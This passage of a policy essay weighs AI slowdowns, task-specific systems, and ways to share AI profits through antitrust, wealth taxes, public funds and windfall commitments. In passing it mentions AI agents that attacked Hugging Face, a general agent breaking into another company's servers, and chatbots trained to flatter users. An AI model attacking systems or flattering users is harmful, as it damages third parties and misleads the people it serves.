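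Whether the leader gains depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a year. If everyone stops training, the gap stays at 20 during the freeze, and the leader keeps selling the best product. If a law limits only the leader to 5 points a year, the rival catches up in four years. Amodei wants limits on American companies but also wants to keep China behind them, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese official has good reason to see that as a freeze that preserves the American lead.

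Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it for a year would result in six million more deaths. The delay would have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.075 percentage points to save as many people in expectation. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But if new treatments reached poor patients as slowly as HIV medicines did, a delay would harm those patients less than it would harm rich ones.

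Companies also find it hard to slow down together. Each does best by racing while the others wait, so they all race. Basu compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between competitors could solve the problem, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing. Antitrust law is one of the tools the critics favour most, and here it hinders the other side's main request. A law that bound every company would avoid most of this conflict, but Trump has rejected a slowdown.

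The essay on Schneier's site opposes pauses and bans on new data centres because they don't change who benefits from AI. It argues for steering the technology towards the public good without slowing its improvement. The weakness of this position is that the tax and company laws it proposes would probably take years to pass, so people who share its aims have their own reason to want slower AI development.

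### Building systems for defined tasks

To avoid much of the problem, Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for defined tasks instead of general systems, because engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for. Engineers can check whether a program that reads mammograms finds tumours, but nobody can list everything a general agent might do. Systems with a defined task would also need less data and computing, so more organisations could build them. This is one of the critics' best proposals even for people who fear loss of control, because a program that only reads mammograms can't break into another company's servers.

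The obvious objection is that companies building only narrow tools will lose customers and investors to companies selling a general model that can write, translate and program for one price. Even a company that agreed with Gebru and Torres might have to ignore them to survive, which is a reason to put their recommendation into law. Regulators could require developers to show that a system works for each high-stakes use before anyone sells it for that use, much as they approve medicines for particular conditions. The law would also need to limit training, because a rule about sales would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous general model for its own use.

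A clearly defined task can also be a bad one, as with Lavender, the tool that reportedly helped the Israeli army compile kill lists.

### Who owns AI and who gets the money

The essay on Schneier's site uses the example of a doctor's AI assistant to distinguish technological problems from problems of capitalism. The same software might give a doctor more time with each patient, or let managers assign her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. The essay proposes making AI companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law, and requiring companies to serve others besides their majority shareholders.

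The distinction is useful because better alignment would not save the four doctors' jobs, and a profits tax would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the two kinds of problem overlap more than the essay suggests. For example, it lists chatbot flattery as a technological problem, then explains that developers choose to train models that please their users.

Switzerland has adopted a form of public ownership. Its universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built the Apertus model with licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. Apertus doesn't compete with the leading commercial models, so it gives people an alternative for ordinary tasks but no control over the systems most likely to be dangerous. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which the legislature still has to fund.

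Antitrust has a mixed record. After the American government proved that Google held illegal monopolies, it asked a court to make the company sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI offered to buy it, so a sale intended to weaken one powerful AI company could have strengthened another. In September 2025 the judge declined to order the sale. The government lost its case against Meta two months later. Blocking mergers may be easier than undoing them. The AI Now Institute gives the example of the chip designer Arm, which prospered on its own after Nvidia failed to acquire it.

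Efforts against concentrated power can also provoke resistance from people who stand to gain from it, or give ambitious people the idea of seeking power. To reduce these risks, 80,000 Hours prefers audits and transparency, which are harder to misuse, and advises campaigners to use less adversarial language.

Some companies already have a wider legal duty of the kind the essay recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit. But only shareholders can sue directors who neglect this duty, so the public cannot enforce it.

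Basu proposes a special tax on the wealth of the very rich, to be given to people below a certain income. He fears that oligarchs with swarms of AI agents could become more powerful than most governments. Norway, Spain and Switzerland already tax wealth, but ordinary rates would not curb that power. A fortune that grows by 10 per cent a year becomes 6.7 times as large in 20 years. With a 2 per cent tax each year, it still becomes 4.5 times as large. Such a tax could raise a lot of money for poor people, but to shrink these fortunes it would have to take more each year than they gain.

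Anthropic's economic proposals include capital accounts, wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei adds that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. The United States has adopted a small version of capital accounts, which gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 per cent a year, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the age of 18, which would not replace many months' wages.

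Public funds could share the gains from AI without waiting for each owner's consent. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a state could do the same with shares in AI companies. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it created no dividend for citizens, and the stake gave officials another way to influence the company. A fund meant to spread power would need managers whom the sitting government couldn't direct.

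A *windfall commitment* is a company's advance promise to give away part of any enormous profit. A company might promise half of all profits above 1 per cent of the world's annual output, which is now roughly $120 trillion. The company would owe nothing until it earned more than $1.2 trillion in a year, so the promise costs almost nothing today and should be easy to get. OpenAI's removal of its cap on investors' returns suggests that such a promise would also be easy to break. It would be worth little unless it were a contract that someone outside the company could enforce, even after the company had become rich and wanted to back out.
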